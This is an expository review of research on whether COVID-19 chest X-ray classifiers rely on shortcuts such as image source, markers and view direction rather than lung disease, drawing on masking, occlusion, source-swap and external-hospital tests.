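In *COVIDGR dataset and COVID-SDNet methodology for predicting COVID-19*, Tabik, Sevillano-García and colleagues (2020) removed more of these differences by using 426 positive and 426 negative images from one hospital in Granada, Spain, all taken with the same equipment and in the same view. Radiologists graded each positive image from "normal" to "severe" by how much of the lungs looked abnormal.

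Their best method, COVID-SDNet, was 76% accurate in repeated cross-validation. COVID-Net, retrained on the same images, reached 68%, compared with 93.3% on COVIDx. COVIDx has a third class, which would normally make its task harder.

COVID-SDNet's sensitivity followed the visible disease closely:

| Radiologists' grade | Positive images | Share COVID-SDNet identified |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 76 | 28% |
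| Mild | 100 | 62% |
| Moderate | 171 | 87% |
| Severe | 79 | 98% |

The network also labelled about 20% of the uninfected patients positive, so its detection rate for infected patients with normal-looking lungs was only slightly higher than its false-positive rate. A network that recognised infected patients by lettering or equipment would not be expected to follow the radiologists' grades this way. Sicker patients might still differ in posture or wires, but using a single view limits differences in posture, and the method cropped each image to a box around the lungs. A plain ResNet-50 was about as accurate without cropping (74.3%) as with it (74.6%).

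### Ten networks and a national collection

The Granada and Turin datasets are small. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* (2024), Harkness, Frangi and colleagues trained ten published types of network, including COVID-Net, on 20,515 X-ray examinations from the UK's National COVID-19 Chest Imaging Database. The images came from 25 hospitals, and 8,337 were positive, meaning that the patient had a positive swab between 14 days before and 28 days after the X-ray.

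The team tested the networks on held-out images from the national collection, on 11,204 images from hospitals in Leeds that had supplied no training data, and on the Granada dataset. They also made two altered versions of the Leeds test set, using patients whose records showed whether they had another kind of pneumonia.

| Test images | AUC, ten networks | AUC, Xception Net |
|---|---|---|
| National collection, held out | 0.63–0.75 | 0.75 |
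| Leeds | 0.65–0.78 | 0.78 |
| Leeds, other pneumonias removed | 0.73–0.88 | 0.88 |
| Leeds, other pneumonias counted as positive | 0.66–0.75 | 0.75 |
| Granada | 0.59–0.71 | 0.71 |

The networks did about as well in Leeds as on the national collection. This is consistent with their having learned something other than how images from particular hospitals look, although British hospitals may also share practices and equipment. All the AUCs are far below the 0.998 that Zhang and colleagues obtained on QaTa-COV19.

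Some of this performance may still come from a shortcut. In the training data, 83% of positive images and 65% of negative ones were antero-posterior views, in which the X-rays pass from front to back. Hospitals use this view when a patient is too ill to stand in the usual position. Calling every antero-posterior image positive would give a sensitivity of 83%, a specificity of 35% and an AUC of 0.59. The weakest network had an AUC of only 0.63 on the national collection. Xception Net, the best of the ten, also produced more false positives on antero-posterior views in Leeds.

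All of Granada's images are of the opposite, postero-anterior view, so the direction of the X-rays could not help Xception Net there, and it still scored 0.71. Its miss rate also fell as the radiologists' severity grades rose, from 99% of infected patients whose lungs looked normal to about 94% of mild cases, about 70% of moderate cases and 33% of severe ones. It missed far more cases than COVID-SDNet, partly because it labelled few Granada images positive. Harkness and colleagues kept the cut-off at 0.5 for every dataset, and the Granada team had defined a positive image differently, by a swab within 24 hours.

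### COVID-19 or pneumonia in general?

A network could correctly detect pneumonia from the lungs and still fail to distinguish COVID-19 from other pneumonias. When other pneumonias, the negatives that look most like COVID-19, were removed from the Leeds test data, Xception Net's AUC rose from 0.78 to 0.88. Other pneumonias were evidently a large source of its errors.

Counting other pneumonias as positive instead turns the test into one for pneumonia of any kind. A pure pneumonia detector would give COVID-19 and other pneumonias similar scores, so it should do as well on this test as on the one without other pneumonias. All ten networks did worse, and Xception Net fell from 0.88 to 0.75. On average, they must have given other pneumonias lower scores than COVID-19.

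Xception Net wrongly labelled about 40% of patients with other pneumonias as having COVID-19. It correctly identified 65% of patients with COVID-19, and its published accuracy and sensitivity imply a false-positive rate of about 23% among all uninfected patients in Leeds. So it responded to pneumonia in general, but more strongly to COVID-19.

Harkness and colleagues also point to precision, which for Xception Net rose from 34% in the full Leeds test to 98% when other pneumonias were excluded. Most of that increase comes from the higher share of positive images. The published figures imply that nearly nine in ten of the remaining images were positive, so even random labelling would have had a precision close to 90%. The AUC does not depend on the share of positive images, but with so few negatives it is less certain than the size of the Leeds collection suggests.

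The networks may have used more than the lungs to distinguish COVID-19 from other pneumonias. Harkness and colleagues labelled every image from before 2019 as negative, so the networks could have given some other pneumonias lower COVID-19 scores because the images looked older. When they trained Xception Net on images cropped to a box around the lungs, its error rate on other pneumonias rose from 40% to 51%, which suggests that it had been using something outside the box.

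## Does success without the lungs prove that an ordinary classifier ignores them?

The networks that Sadre and colleagues tested on radiographs without lungs had also been trained on such images. A published classifier such as DarkCovidNet learned from whole images, so it could have used the lungs, their surroundings or both. To find out which, an investigator has to train the network on whole images and then test it with the lungs covered. Haynes, Johnston and Elyan (2024) did this with six COVID-19 classifiers in *Generalisation challenges in deep learning models for medical imagery*.

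### Information that exists and information a network uses

Retraining on images with the lungs masked tests only whether the dataset contains clues outside the lungs. A network trained on whole images might never learn those clues if the lungs contained easier ones. Testing that network on masked images without retraining it shows whether it did. If it can still tell positive images from negative ones, it must have learned something outside the lungs.

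An ordinary classifier may have learned to use the lungs as well. Suppose a network gives an image two points for a letter that appears only in the positive archive, and one point for haze in the lungs. Haze is present in 60% of infected patients and 20% of uninfected ones. On whole images, every positive scores 2 or 3 and every negative scores 0 or 1, so the AUC is 1.0. With the lungs covered, every positive scores 2 and every negative scores 0, so the AUC is still 1.0. At a new hospital that doesn't use the letter, haze alone determines the score, and the AUC is 0.70. The masking test shows that the letter is enough to classify the images, but it doesn't show whether the network also uses haze.

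A large fall in performance is also ambiguous. It means the network relied on something under the mask, but that could be diseased tissue, the contrast of the film or a wire crossing the chest.

### How a black box can mislead a network

A radiograph with a black rectangle over the chest is unlike anything in an ordinary training set, and a network may respond to the rectangle itself. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) documents this problem for photographs. In one of its examples, reproduced in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a ResNet-50 gave a picture of a flatworm a wrong label, such as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", whichever patches the experimenters blacked out. Blurring the pixels instead reduced the bias, but a person could still roughly tell what the blurred images showed.

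The resulting error can go in either direction. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) found that networks sometimes recognise an object from the shape of the mask that hides it, which makes the rest of the picture look more informative than it is. In other cases the mask's colour pushes the network towards a wrong class. With black masks, for example, a network often mistook a prairie grouse for a black grouse. An investigator could then underestimate how much the network relies on the parts still visible.

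If a box shifts every score by the same amount, the AUC stays the same because the ranking of the images doesn't change, although accuracy at a fixed cut-off may fall sharply. But the AUC may change if the box affects positive and negative images differently, so investigators often add a control with a box placed somewhere else in the image.

### Covering the lungs after training

Haynes and colleagues trained their classifiers on COVID-Xray-5k, a dataset with 184 COVID-19 images from the Cohen collection and 5,000 negatives from CheXpert. An image's source therefore perfectly predicts its label, and its resolution largely does too. The negatives measure at most 500 by 500 pixels, while the positives range from 500 to 3,500 pixels.

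The six classifiers differed mainly in what they had learned beforehand:

- **DarkCovidNet** was the network of Ozturk and colleagues, trained with their published code.
- **Deep-COVID** was a ResNet pretrained on ImageNet. Training on radiographs changed only its last layer, so all its filters came from photographs.
- **DenseNet (ImageNet)** was a DenseNet-121 that started from photographs but adjusted all its layers to the radiographs.
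- **DenseNet (NIH)** had an extra stage of pretraining, in which it learned to separate pneumonia from normal images in the NIH collection.
- **DenseNet (DeepCOVID-XR)** started from the published weights of DeepCOVID-XR, which had already learned from NIH images and from more than 3,000 COVID-19 images in a private clinical collection.
- **Conv-4** was a simple network with four convolutional layers, included as a baseline.

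For the occlusion test, Haynes and colleagues placed a black box by hand over the lungs in each internal test image. A control version had a black box in a random place. They did not retrain the networks on either version.

They also ran the networks on three external datasets. External I combined 152 newer COVID-19 images from the Cohen collection with 304 normal and pneumonia images from a Brazilian hospital. Haynes and colleagues considered it a weak external test because some positives came from the same websites as the training images. External II came from a public competition and had 1,752 COVID-19 images and 671 others, from the Valencian image bank and hospitals in Turkey, the United States, Canada and Brazil. External III was the Granada dataset. The table gives AUCs averaged over three training runs.

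| Network | Internal, whole | Random box | Lungs boxed out | External I | External II | External III |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkCovidNet | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.842 | 0.553 | 0.552 | 0.510 |
| Deep-COVID | 0.989 | 0.982 | 0.910 | 0.652 | 0.677 | 0.609 |
| DenseNet (ImageNet) | 0.946 | 0.917 | 0.877 | 0.718 | 0.569 | 0.571 |
| DenseNet (NIH) | 0.629 | 0.597 | 0.453 | 0.672 | 0.764 | 0.743 |
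| DenseNet (DeepCOVID-XR) | 0.881 | 0.864 | 0.614 | 0.782 | 0.825 | 0.772 |
| Conv-4 | 0.840 | 0.781 | 0.761 | 0.612 | 0.547 | 0.505 |

The four networks without radiograph pretraining still had AUCs between 0.76 and 0.91 when the lungs were covered. They had trained on whole images, so this is direct evidence that they had learned clues outside the lungs. People, not a segmentation program, placed the boxes over the lungs, so diseased lung tissue missed by segmentation can't explain the result.

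The ImageNet version of DenseNet lost only 0.04 of AUC between the random box and the chest box, and Haynes and colleagues conclude from this that such networks rely almost exclusively on features outside the lungs. That doesn't follow, because the imaginary network with the letter and the haze would lose no AUC.

DarkCovidNet, in contrast, did use something in the middle of the image. Its AUC fell by 0.158 when the box covered the lungs and by only 0.001 when the box was in a random place, although a central box may also be more disruptive than a random one. But its AUC in Granada was 0.510, which is no better than guessing, so whatever it used in the lung area did not help it recognise COVID-19 at another hospital.

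### Pretraining on radiographs

The fairest test of pretraining compares the ImageNet and NIH versions of DenseNet, which had the same architecture and the same final training. The ImageNet version scored much higher on the internal test (0.946 to 0.629), but the NIH version scored almost 0.2 higher on the competition images and in Granada. Covering the lungs reduced the NIH version's score to 0.453, slightly below chance.

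Haynes and colleagues suggest that pretraining on a related task makes a network less likely to rely on easy but irrelevant differences. The NIH version had learned to detect pneumonia, and it may have remained a pneumonia detector after the last round of training. That would explain its poor internal score if many of the Stanford negatives had other lung diseases.

DenseNet (DeepCOVID-XR) had the best external results, but it had been trained on thousands more COVID-19 images. To separate the two effects, Haynes and colleagues tested the DeepCOVID-XR weights without further training. The AUCs on the three external datasets were 0.581, 0.618 and 0.637. Training on COVID-Xray-5k raised them to 0.782, 0.825 and 0.772.

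This is surprising, because COVID-Xray-5k has complete source confounding, so training on it should teach a network to recognise archives. Yet at least one network learned something from it that also worked on other data. A network that starts with useful features for reading radiographs may still improve them, even when the dataset makes a shortcut available.

### Does failing the occlusion test predict failure elsewhere?

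If it did, researchers without access to another hospital's images could use the occlusion test instead, as Haynes and colleagues recommend. They measured stability as the standard deviation of a network's AUC over the internal and external datasets. The two networks pretrained on radiographs had standard deviations of 0.050 and 0.063, and the other four ranged from 0.149 to 0.232. The two stable networks also did worst with the lungs covered.

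This measure is flawed because a network that performs equally poorly everywhere counts as stable. The DeepCOVID-XR weights without further training had the lowest standard deviation, 0.046, although none of their external AUCs exceeded 0.64.

The average external AUC is a better guide. It was 0.73 and 0.79 for the two networks pretrained on radiographs and between 0.54 and 0.65 for the other four, so the link between the two tests still holds, but only because of the difference between those two groups. Among the other four, Deep-COVID had both the highest AUC with the lungs covered and the highest external average, and the ImageNet DenseNet was second on both. With six networks, two of which were pretrained on the same collection, the result could reflect pretraining as much as any general rule about occlusion.

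How much a classifier seems to depend on the lungs also varies with the measure used. When the box moved from a random place to the lungs, DarkCovidNet lost slightly more AUC than the NIH version of DenseNet (0.157 against 0.144). By that measure it depended on the lung area at least as much, but its remaining AUC was much higher (0.842 against 0.453), which would suggest that it depended on the lungs much less.

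Haynes and colleagues mention further limits. A box over the chest may also hide a laterality marker, which would make a network that relies on markers look better than it is. Placing boxes by hand is practical only for small test sets, and the test cannot detect misleading cues inside the lungs.

### Whole-image networks on PadChest

Sourget and colleagues combined both kinds of experiment on 93,203 PadChest images. They trained DenseNet-121 separately on whole images, images without lungs and images of only the lungs, using both outlines and boxes to mark the lungs. They then tested every network on every version. The labels were pneumonia, an enlarged heart, collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis), air around the lung (pneumothorax) and fluid around the lung (effusion), so this is evidence about chest X-ray classifiers in general.

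When training and test images had the same masking, all the networks did fairly well, with AUCs for effusion from 0.85 to 0.93. Together with the earlier figure of at least 0.74 for pneumonia with the lungs boxed out, this shows that both the lungs and their surroundings contained useful information.

For all five conditions, the networks trained on whole images did better on images without lungs than on images cut down to the lung outlines. On the lungs alone, they scored close to chance or below it for atelectasis, effusion and pneumonia. This is stronger evidence against reliance on the lungs than a good score on images without them, because a network that could recognise pneumonia from lung tissue alone should have scored above chance.

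However, the poor results on isolated lungs may partly reflect how different a pair of cut-out lungs on a black background looks from a whole X-ray. Sourget and colleagues compared the numbers in the network's last hidden layer for whole and masked images using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The average similarity to the whole image was 0.90 with the outlined lungs removed, 0.83 with the lungs boxed out, and 0.76 with only the outlined lungs left. Results on isolated lungs improved considerably when the cut-out was a box instead of an outline, which brought back some context and any clues near the lungs.

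The anatomy around the lungs is sometimes legitimately useful to a classifier. In *MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification* (2025), a ResNet-50 given the lungs with a margin of surrounding anatomy distinguished abnormalities about as well overall as one given the whole image.

Some of the information outside the lungs was also about the patient rather than the disease. The simple model based on year of birth, sex and the direction of the X-rays had an AUC of only 0.60 for pneumonia, but between 0.70 and 0.77 for the four other conditions. A network can estimate age and sex from bones and soft tissue, so age and sex could account for more of its success in detecting an enlarged heart than in detecting pneumonia.

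Sourget and colleagues gave 75 radiographs to a radiology resident with five years of experience to check whether a doctor could still recognise disease in the masked images. The images without lungs contained 35 instances of the five conditions, and the resident found two. Both were in images with outline masks, and one was an enlarged heart, which such a mask leaves visible. This was only one reader, who had practised on ten images and did not know the direction of the X-rays. The resident also had difficulty with the full images. Still, finding only two of the 35 makes it unlikely that the networks' scores came mainly from obvious disease that the masks had failed to cover.

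Sourget and colleagues also tested the networks on whole NIH images. Those trained with the lungs boxed out scored 0.52 for pneumonia, compared with 0.62 for those trained on whole images. This suggests that the clues around the lungs were largely specific to the Spanish hospital, although for the networks trained without the lungs, the type of image was new as well as the hospital.

### Innocent explanations

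Real signs of disease can appear outside a lung mask. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) measured how much of the disease marked by radiologists falls inside a generous outline around the lungs and heart. The average was 99.0% in CheXpert, 98.0% in VinDr-CXR and 96.3% in NIH images. Little visible disease lies beyond the chest cavity, but the outline includes the heart and the space between the lungs, which a tight lung mask does not cover.

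The heart is most useful as a clue when heart disease is one of the possible diagnoses. In *MultiCOVID*, Hardy-Werbin, Maiques and colleagues (2023) trained networks to sort radiographs from a hospital group in Barcelona into COVID-19, heart failure, other pneumonia and healthy. Separate networks trained on whole images, on lungs alone and on images without lungs had accuracies between 67% and 74%. Hardy-Werbin and colleagues point out that heart size is a legitimate clue for this task, while oxygen tubes in the nose and intravenous catheters might mislead the networks. The final system used only the lungs.

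Those accuracies are less informative than they look. Healthy people supplied 69% of the samples (5,909 of 8,578), so if the test images had the same mix, a program that called every image healthy would have been about as accurate. Every COVID-19 image dated from March to May 2020 and every other image from 2019 or earlier, so a change in equipment or routine could also have helped the classifier recognize COVID-19 images, even within one hospital group.

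Tubes and electrodes are a more worrying explanation than heart size, because they indicate illness only after someone has noticed and treated it. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, cite a network that detected pneumothorax with an AUC of 0.940 in patients with a chest drain, the usual treatment, and 0.770 in patients without one. Untreated patients are the ones who most need a diagnosis. In the paper's own test, MedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and text, showed a much smaller gap, 0.840 to 0.812. Errors in the drain labels may have hidden part of the gap, since three of the five images the researchers inspected by eye showed a drain despite being labelled "no drain".

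For COVID-19, these explanations are hard to reconcile with the external results of Haynes and colleagues. If DarkCovidNet had learned real signs of the disease outside the lungs, some of them should have helped on the Granada images. Tubes might have helped less there, because all the images are of the view hospitals normally take with the patient standing, and standing patients probably have fewer tubes. But DarkCovidNet also scored only 0.552 on the competition images, which came from many hospitals.

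### Masking tests on newer models

Recent tests examine foundation models, which are trained on very large datasets and can then be used for many tasks. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) used 452 radiographs on which a radiologist had drawn a box around a finding, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart. They asked each system whether the finding was present, then blacked out the box and asked again. One system was a simple classifier built on RAD-DINO, a foundation model for chest X-rays. Five were vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in words, and two were language models that received only the question. Two radiologists read 100 of the same images. The table shows the results for the radiologists and the four systems whose answers depended on the image.

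| Reader | Correct answers changed, finding hidden | Correct answers changed, far corner hidden |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5% | 5.6% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8% | 3.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5% | 9.8% |
| RAD-DINO classifier | 6.3% | 0.9% |
| First radiologist | 38.4% | 4.7% |
| Second radiologist | 13.3% | 0% |

With the finding covered, the RAD-DINO classifier kept nearly 94% of its correct answers and the second radiologist kept almost 87%, so the classifier's result alone is not enough to show that it used a shortcut. Some findings spread beyond their boxes, some patients had a second box that stayed visible, and the radiologists were told to judge from whatever was left. Judging a network fairly therefore requires comparing it with people who read the same masked images, and the COVID-19 studies lacked that comparison.

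The unfamiliarity of masked images may also have affected these numbers. "Yes" was the correct answer for all 452 radiographs, and the RAD-DINO classifier still answered yes in 77% of cases when random noise replaced the radiograph. A classifier that tends to answer yes to unfamiliar images will therefore keep its correct answers here even without any evidence. By contrast, the vision-language models in the table answered no to the noise whenever they gave an answer.

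In *CheXthought*, Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026) blacked out the relevant part of the anatomy and counted how often four vision-language models still reported the hidden finding. MedGemma 1.5 did so in 47.4% of cases and the other three in 4% to 19.6%. All four also reported findings when they received no image, so at least some of their answers about the blacked-out images may have been guesses based on the question rather than on clues elsewhere in the radiograph.

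Lotfinia and colleagues avoided part of this problem by replacing the whole radiograph with another patient's. The RAD-DINO classifier changed 59.5% of its correct answers when the two patients differed on the finding in question, and 17.7% when they did not. It was clearly using the image, even though covering the marked finding had changed few of its answers. The swap cannot show which part of the image it used, because two patients who differ in a disease may also differ in their tubes, their posture and the machine that X-rayed them.

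## How far did performance fall on images from other hospitals?

An external test changes only the source of the radiographs and leaves the images complete, so it avoids the black boxes that complicate masking studies. Few developers ran one. AuntMinnie's *AI falls short diagnosing COVID-19 in real-world trial*, a radiology news article, cites a literature review of 62 COVID-19 imaging models. None of the 45 diagnostic models in the review had been tested prospectively, on new patients as they arrived. The review covered both CT scans and X-rays, in papers released up to October 2020. Of its 62 papers, 48 reported only internal tests and 13 reported external ones. In one of those 13, the supposedly external dataset included collections used for training.

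Much of the evidence therefore comes from researchers who rebuilt other groups' classifiers and ran them on new images.

### The Washington audit

According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, most groups had published directions for building a model instead of the trained model, so DeGrave, Janizek and Lee could not simply download the networks they wanted to test. The same directions can also produce different networks because training involves chance. The team built one network representative of those in dozens of studies, made small changes to it, and audited hundreds of versions on thousands of radiographs.

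The researchers trained the networks on a dataset assembled in the same way as those in the published papers. They tested each network on held-out images from that dataset and on a second dataset used to represent new hospitals. Performance stayed high on the internal test, but accuracy fell by half on the external one, according to the Allen School. Janizek told Physics World that the choice of data had a large effect and the choice of architecture a limited one, so the drop was probably not specific to one network design.

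The Allen School and the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging both say that "accuracy" halved, but neither gives a figure for before or after. Physics World mentions a drop without giving its size. News stories often use "accuracy" for any measure of performance, and here the measure makes a great difference:

| What fell by half | Before | After | What the second figure means |
|---|---|---|---|
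| Accuracy, with equal classes | 98% | 49% | Guessing |
| AUC | 1.00 | 0.50 | Guessing |
| The AUC's margin over guessing | 1.00 | 0.75 | The infected patient scores higher in three pairs out of four |

These figures are only illustrations. In the first two cases, the networks would have learned nothing that worked at another hospital. In the third, they would have done as well as Xception Net, the best of the ten networks on the UK's national collection. The published accounts are good evidence of a large fall, but they don't show that the networks were guessing.

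The team also trained networks on the second dataset, and these also did worse on external data. All the images in that dataset came from a single region, which might reduce source confounding but evidently did not eliminate it. That isn't very surprising, since a region can contain many hospitals with very different shares of infected patients, as the Italian data of Barbano and colleagues showed.

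### Five networks and two sources of data

In *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning*, Dhont, Wolfs and Verhaegen (2022) trained four standard CNNs pretrained on ImageNet (VGG19, ResNet50, InceptionV3 and DenseNet201) and added a version of COVID-Net with its published weights.

Their first dataset came from BIMCV and included only radiographs taken on the same day as a swab test. The second was a two-class release of COVIDx. All its negatives came from the RSNA pneumonia challenge and all its positives from five other collections, so it had complete source confounding. Each test set had 300 positive and 300 negative images. The team resized all images to 512 by 512 pixels and applied histogram equalisation, which spreads each image's brightness values evenly over the same range.

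The accuracies in the table are calculated from the precision and sensitivity that Dhont and colleagues report, which is possible because the classes were equal in size. For example, VGG19, trained on COVIDx and tested on BIMCV, had a sensitivity of 0.44, so it found 132 of the 300 positives. Its precision was 0.56, so it labelled about 236 images positive, of which 104 were negative. It therefore classified 132 of the 300 positives and 196 of the 300 negatives correctly, or 55% of the images.

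| Network | Trained on COVIDx: tested on COVIDx → BIMCV | Trained on BIMCV: tested on BIMCV → COVIDx |
|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 92% → 55% | 72% → 60% |
| ResNet50 | 88% → 59% | 71% → 59% |
| InceptionV3 | 91% → 59% | 65% → 63% |
| DenseNet201 | 92% → 58% | 70% → 72% |
| COVID-Net | 88% → 54% | not trained |

The networks trained on COVIDx lost between 29 and 37 percentage points of accuracy on BIMCV and ended up a little better than guessing. Some of that loss was unavoidable, because BIMCV is a harder dataset. Even a VGG19 trained on BIMCV was only 72% accurate there, so one trained elsewhere could not be expected to reach 92%. It is fairer to compare that 72% with the 55% that the VGG19 trained on COVIDx scored on the same test images. The gap shows that the network trained on COVIDx had learned much less about these patients.

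In the other direction, VGG19 and ResNet50 each lost about 12 points, mostly because their false positives nearly doubled. Dhont and colleagues describe the results as relatively consistent, which is true of InceptionV3 and DenseNet201 but not of these two. None of the networks would have made a good screening tool. When the team lowered the cut-off to find 90% of infected patients, precision in the cross-dataset tests was between 0.51 and 0.58, compared with 0.50 for labelling everyone positive.

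The COVIDx result agrees with two described earlier, the failures of Zhang and colleagues' QaTa-COV19 network on BIMCV and of DarkCovidNet in Granada.

### Exchanging the sources

Dhont and colleagues also ran a test in which recognising the source would lead to the wrong answer. They combined the BIMCV positives with the COVIDx negatives in one dataset, and the COVIDx positives with the BIMCV negatives in another. They trained the four standard CNNs on each dataset and tested them on both.

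On held-out images from the mixture they had trained on, the networks had a precision of at least 0.94 and a sensitivity of at least 0.84. On the opposite mixture, VGG19's precision fell to 0.30 and its sensitivity to 0.42. It labelled 126 of the 300 infected patients positive, and its precision implies that it also labelled about 294 uninfected patients positive. Every BIMCV image in its training data was positive, and it labelled 98% of the BIMCV negatives positive. Its accuracy was 22%, much worse than guessing.

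The next table shows how many images each network labelled positive, out of 300 in each class. The false positive counts are approximate because the published figures are rounded.

| Network | BIMCV positive in training: true positives | False positives | BIMCV negative in training: true positives | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 126 | 294 | 15 | 135 |
| ResNet50 | 174 | 284 | 24 | 51 |
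| InceptionV3 | 195 | 293 | 12 | 63 |
| DenseNet201 | 240 | nearly 300 | 12 | 80 |

When BIMCV supplied the negative images in training and the positive images in the test, the networks labelled nearly all the BIMCV test images negative, with a sensitivity of only 0.04 to 0.08. When the roles were reversed, the networks again gave BIMCV images the label that BIMCV images had in training.

The networks were less consistent about the COVIDx images. In the first direction, their training negatives came only from the RSNA challenge, and the new positives came from five other collections. A network that labelled anything unlike an RSNA image positive would have found all 300, while one that labelled only BIMCV-like images positive would have found few. The actual counts fell between these, from 126 to 240, and may partly reflect real recognition of disease.

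This is stronger evidence of a shortcut than an ordinary drop in performance on images from other hospitals. Milder disease or an unfamiliar scanner can reduce a classifier's accuracy to chance, but it is hard to see how either could make it label almost every uninfected patient positive while missing more than half of the infected ones. Still, the test shows only that the classifier relied more on the source of an image than on signs of disease. The imaginary network described earlier, which used both a letter and haze in the lungs, would also fail completely if the letter appeared on the negative images instead.

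### Changing only the healthy images

In *Evaluation of deep learning for COVID‐19 diagnosis*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained VGG19 and ResNet50 to separate COVID-19 images from normal images in either the NIH collection or the paediatric Kaggle set, then tested the models with normal images from the other. The COVID-19 images always came from the Cohen collection.

VGG19 was 97% accurate when the normal X-rays in both training and testing came from the NIH. When the normal X-rays in the test came from children instead, its accuracy fell to 48%. Sensitivity was 0.96 in both tests, but specificity fell from 0.98 to 0.00 because VGG19 labelled every healthy child as having COVID-19. When it was trained with the children's X-rays and tested with the NIH ones, its specificity was 0.01. ResNet50's specificity was 0.00 whether it was trained with the NIH X-rays and tested with the children's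 or the reverse.

Age differs along with the source, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of how a particular hospital's images look. A network whose only healthy examples were children could have learned that an adult chest means COVID-19. That would also be a shortcut, because a classifier that detected haze in the lungs would be unlikely to label a healthy chest positive, whatever its size.

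Kim and colleagues found a similar effect without any COVID-19 images. VGG19 separated normal from pneumonia images with 77% accuracy when both came from the NIH collection, and with 100% accuracy when the two classes came from different collections.

### Published networks on images from Leeds

Before their larger study of ten networks, researchers in Leeds retrained three published designs, COVID-Net, DarkCovidNet and CoroNet, on COVIDx and tested them on local hospital images (Harkness, Hall and colleagues, 2022, *The Pitfalls of Using Open Data to Develop Deep Learning Solutions*). All three classified images as COVID-19, other pneumonia or no pneumonia. CoroNet works in two stages, the first of which uses autoencoders, networks that learn to compress an image and rebuild it.

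The hospital test had 611 images of COVID-19, 299 of other pneumonia and 459 without pneumonia. A second external test used public data, with 1,096 COVID-19 images from four international sites and 1,995 negative images from CheXpert. In the table, the figure in brackets is the average of the three classes' sensitivities. Guessing at random would give 0.33, however many images each class had.

| Network | COVIDx | Public external test | Leeds |
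|---|---|---|---|
| DarkCovidNet | 0.88 (0.80) | 0.43 (0.43) | 0.45 (0.46) |
| CoroNet | 0.88 (0.90) | 0.35 (0.34) | 0.22 (0.30) |
| COVID-Net | 0.86 (0.69) | 0.38 (0.36) | 0.44 (0.39) |

Accuracy for DarkCovidNet and COVID-Net fell by about half in Leeds. A program that called every Leeds image COVID-19 would have been 45% accurate, so on that measure neither network was any use. The average sensitivities are slightly kinder, since DarkCovidNet's 0.46 is above guessing. CoroNet's 0.22 is what a program would score by calling every image "other pneumonia". (Harkness, Hall and colleagues describe CoroNet's fall as 66%, which is the difference in percentage points. As a proportion of the original accuracy it is 75%, another example of how slippery these summaries can be.)

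They argue that domain shift, the ordinary difference between one hospital's images and another's, can't explain such a severe fall. They also found possible shortcuts in COVIDx. Images from one source all measured 299 by 299 pixels, while the RSNA images measured 1,024 by 1,024, so resizing could leave different traces in each. One collection of COVID-19 images consistently showed disk-shaped markers.

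But their own analysis suggests that differences in how the datasets defined their labels could also explain the fall. COVIDx counts every RSNA image with a "lung opacity" as pneumonia. Of 4,305 such images, only 264 had been labelled pneumonia in the original NIH collection, and many of the others showed fluid, masses or other conditions. The normal class in COVIDx contains only healthy chests, whereas "no pneumonia" in Leeds and CheXpert included patients with other lung diseases. A network that had learned the COVIDx definitions would classify many of those patients' images as pneumonia and score lower, without using any shortcut. The Leeds result is therefore convincing evidence that the COVIDx scores did not carry over to hospital patients, but weaker evidence about why.

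### How large is an ordinary fall?

Most image classifiers in radiology do somewhat worse at a new hospital. The systematic review *Radiology artificial intelligence* compared internal and external results in the 77 studies where this was possible. Performance fell by 6% on average and by no more than 10% in 60 studies, but the largest drop was 44%. AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?* describes a similar study in which Alice Yu, Bahram Mohajer and John Eng examined 86 algorithms. More than 80% did worse on external data, and 24% did substantially worse.

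By that standard, the performance of the COVID-19 classifiers fell unusually far. *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* (Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues, 2024) compared a COVID-19 classifier with classifiers for other findings. A CNN trained on a public collection of COVID-19 and normal radiographs had an AUC of 0.99 on held-out images and 0.64 on images from the team's own hospital network in Toronto. For networks trained to recognise five common findings, such as an enlarged heart, the AUC fell by only 0.02 to 0.16 when they were trained on one large public collection and tested on another.

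The team also estimated how much of the internal score came from shortcuts by randomly shuffling the pixels of each image and training a new network on the result. A shuffled radiograph has the same number of dark and bright pixels, but no lungs, bones or letters. The AUC on shuffled COVID-19 data was still 0.80, compared with 0.57 to 0.68 for the common findings. An AUC of 0.80 is 0.30 above chance. Subtracting that 0.30 from the original AUC of 0.99 gives 0.69, close to the 0.64 that the ordinary network achieved in Toronto.

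Disease could have contributed to the AUC of 0.80, because pneumonia makes the lungs brighter on an X-ray. If so, the network trained on shuffled images should also have worked somewhat on shuffled images from Toronto. Its AUC there was 0.53, so most of what it had learned from brightness was specific to the public collection.

Classifiers for conditions other than COVID-19 can also show large falls. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tested networks for ordinary chest findings across four large datasets and reports AUC losses of about 0.2 to 0.3 for those trained on CheXpert. Classifiers for other diseases may also use shortcuts, so the average fall in radiology does not measure how far performance falls without them.

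### Falls without a shortcut

A classifier that correctly uses signs of disease in the lungs can still lose a lot of accuracy because its new patients are less ill. Suppose the infected patients' X-rays are half severe and half moderate at one hospital, and half mild and half normal-looking at another. At COVID-SDNet's detection rates for these grades in Granada, sensitivity would be 92.5% at the first hospital and 45% at the second. If each hospital had equal numbers of infected and uninfected patients, and the network labelled about 20% of the uninfected patients positive, as it did in Granada, accuracy would fall from 86% to 63%.

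In this example, sensitivity would halve without any change in the network's behaviour. The false-positive rate would stay at 20%, because milder illness among the infected doesn't affect images of the uninfected. This is why the many false positives in Kim and colleagues' experiments are more informative than the size of the fall in accuracy. A different mix of uninfected patients can also raise the false-positive rate, especially if many have other kinds of pneumonia, but Kim and colleagues used normal images.

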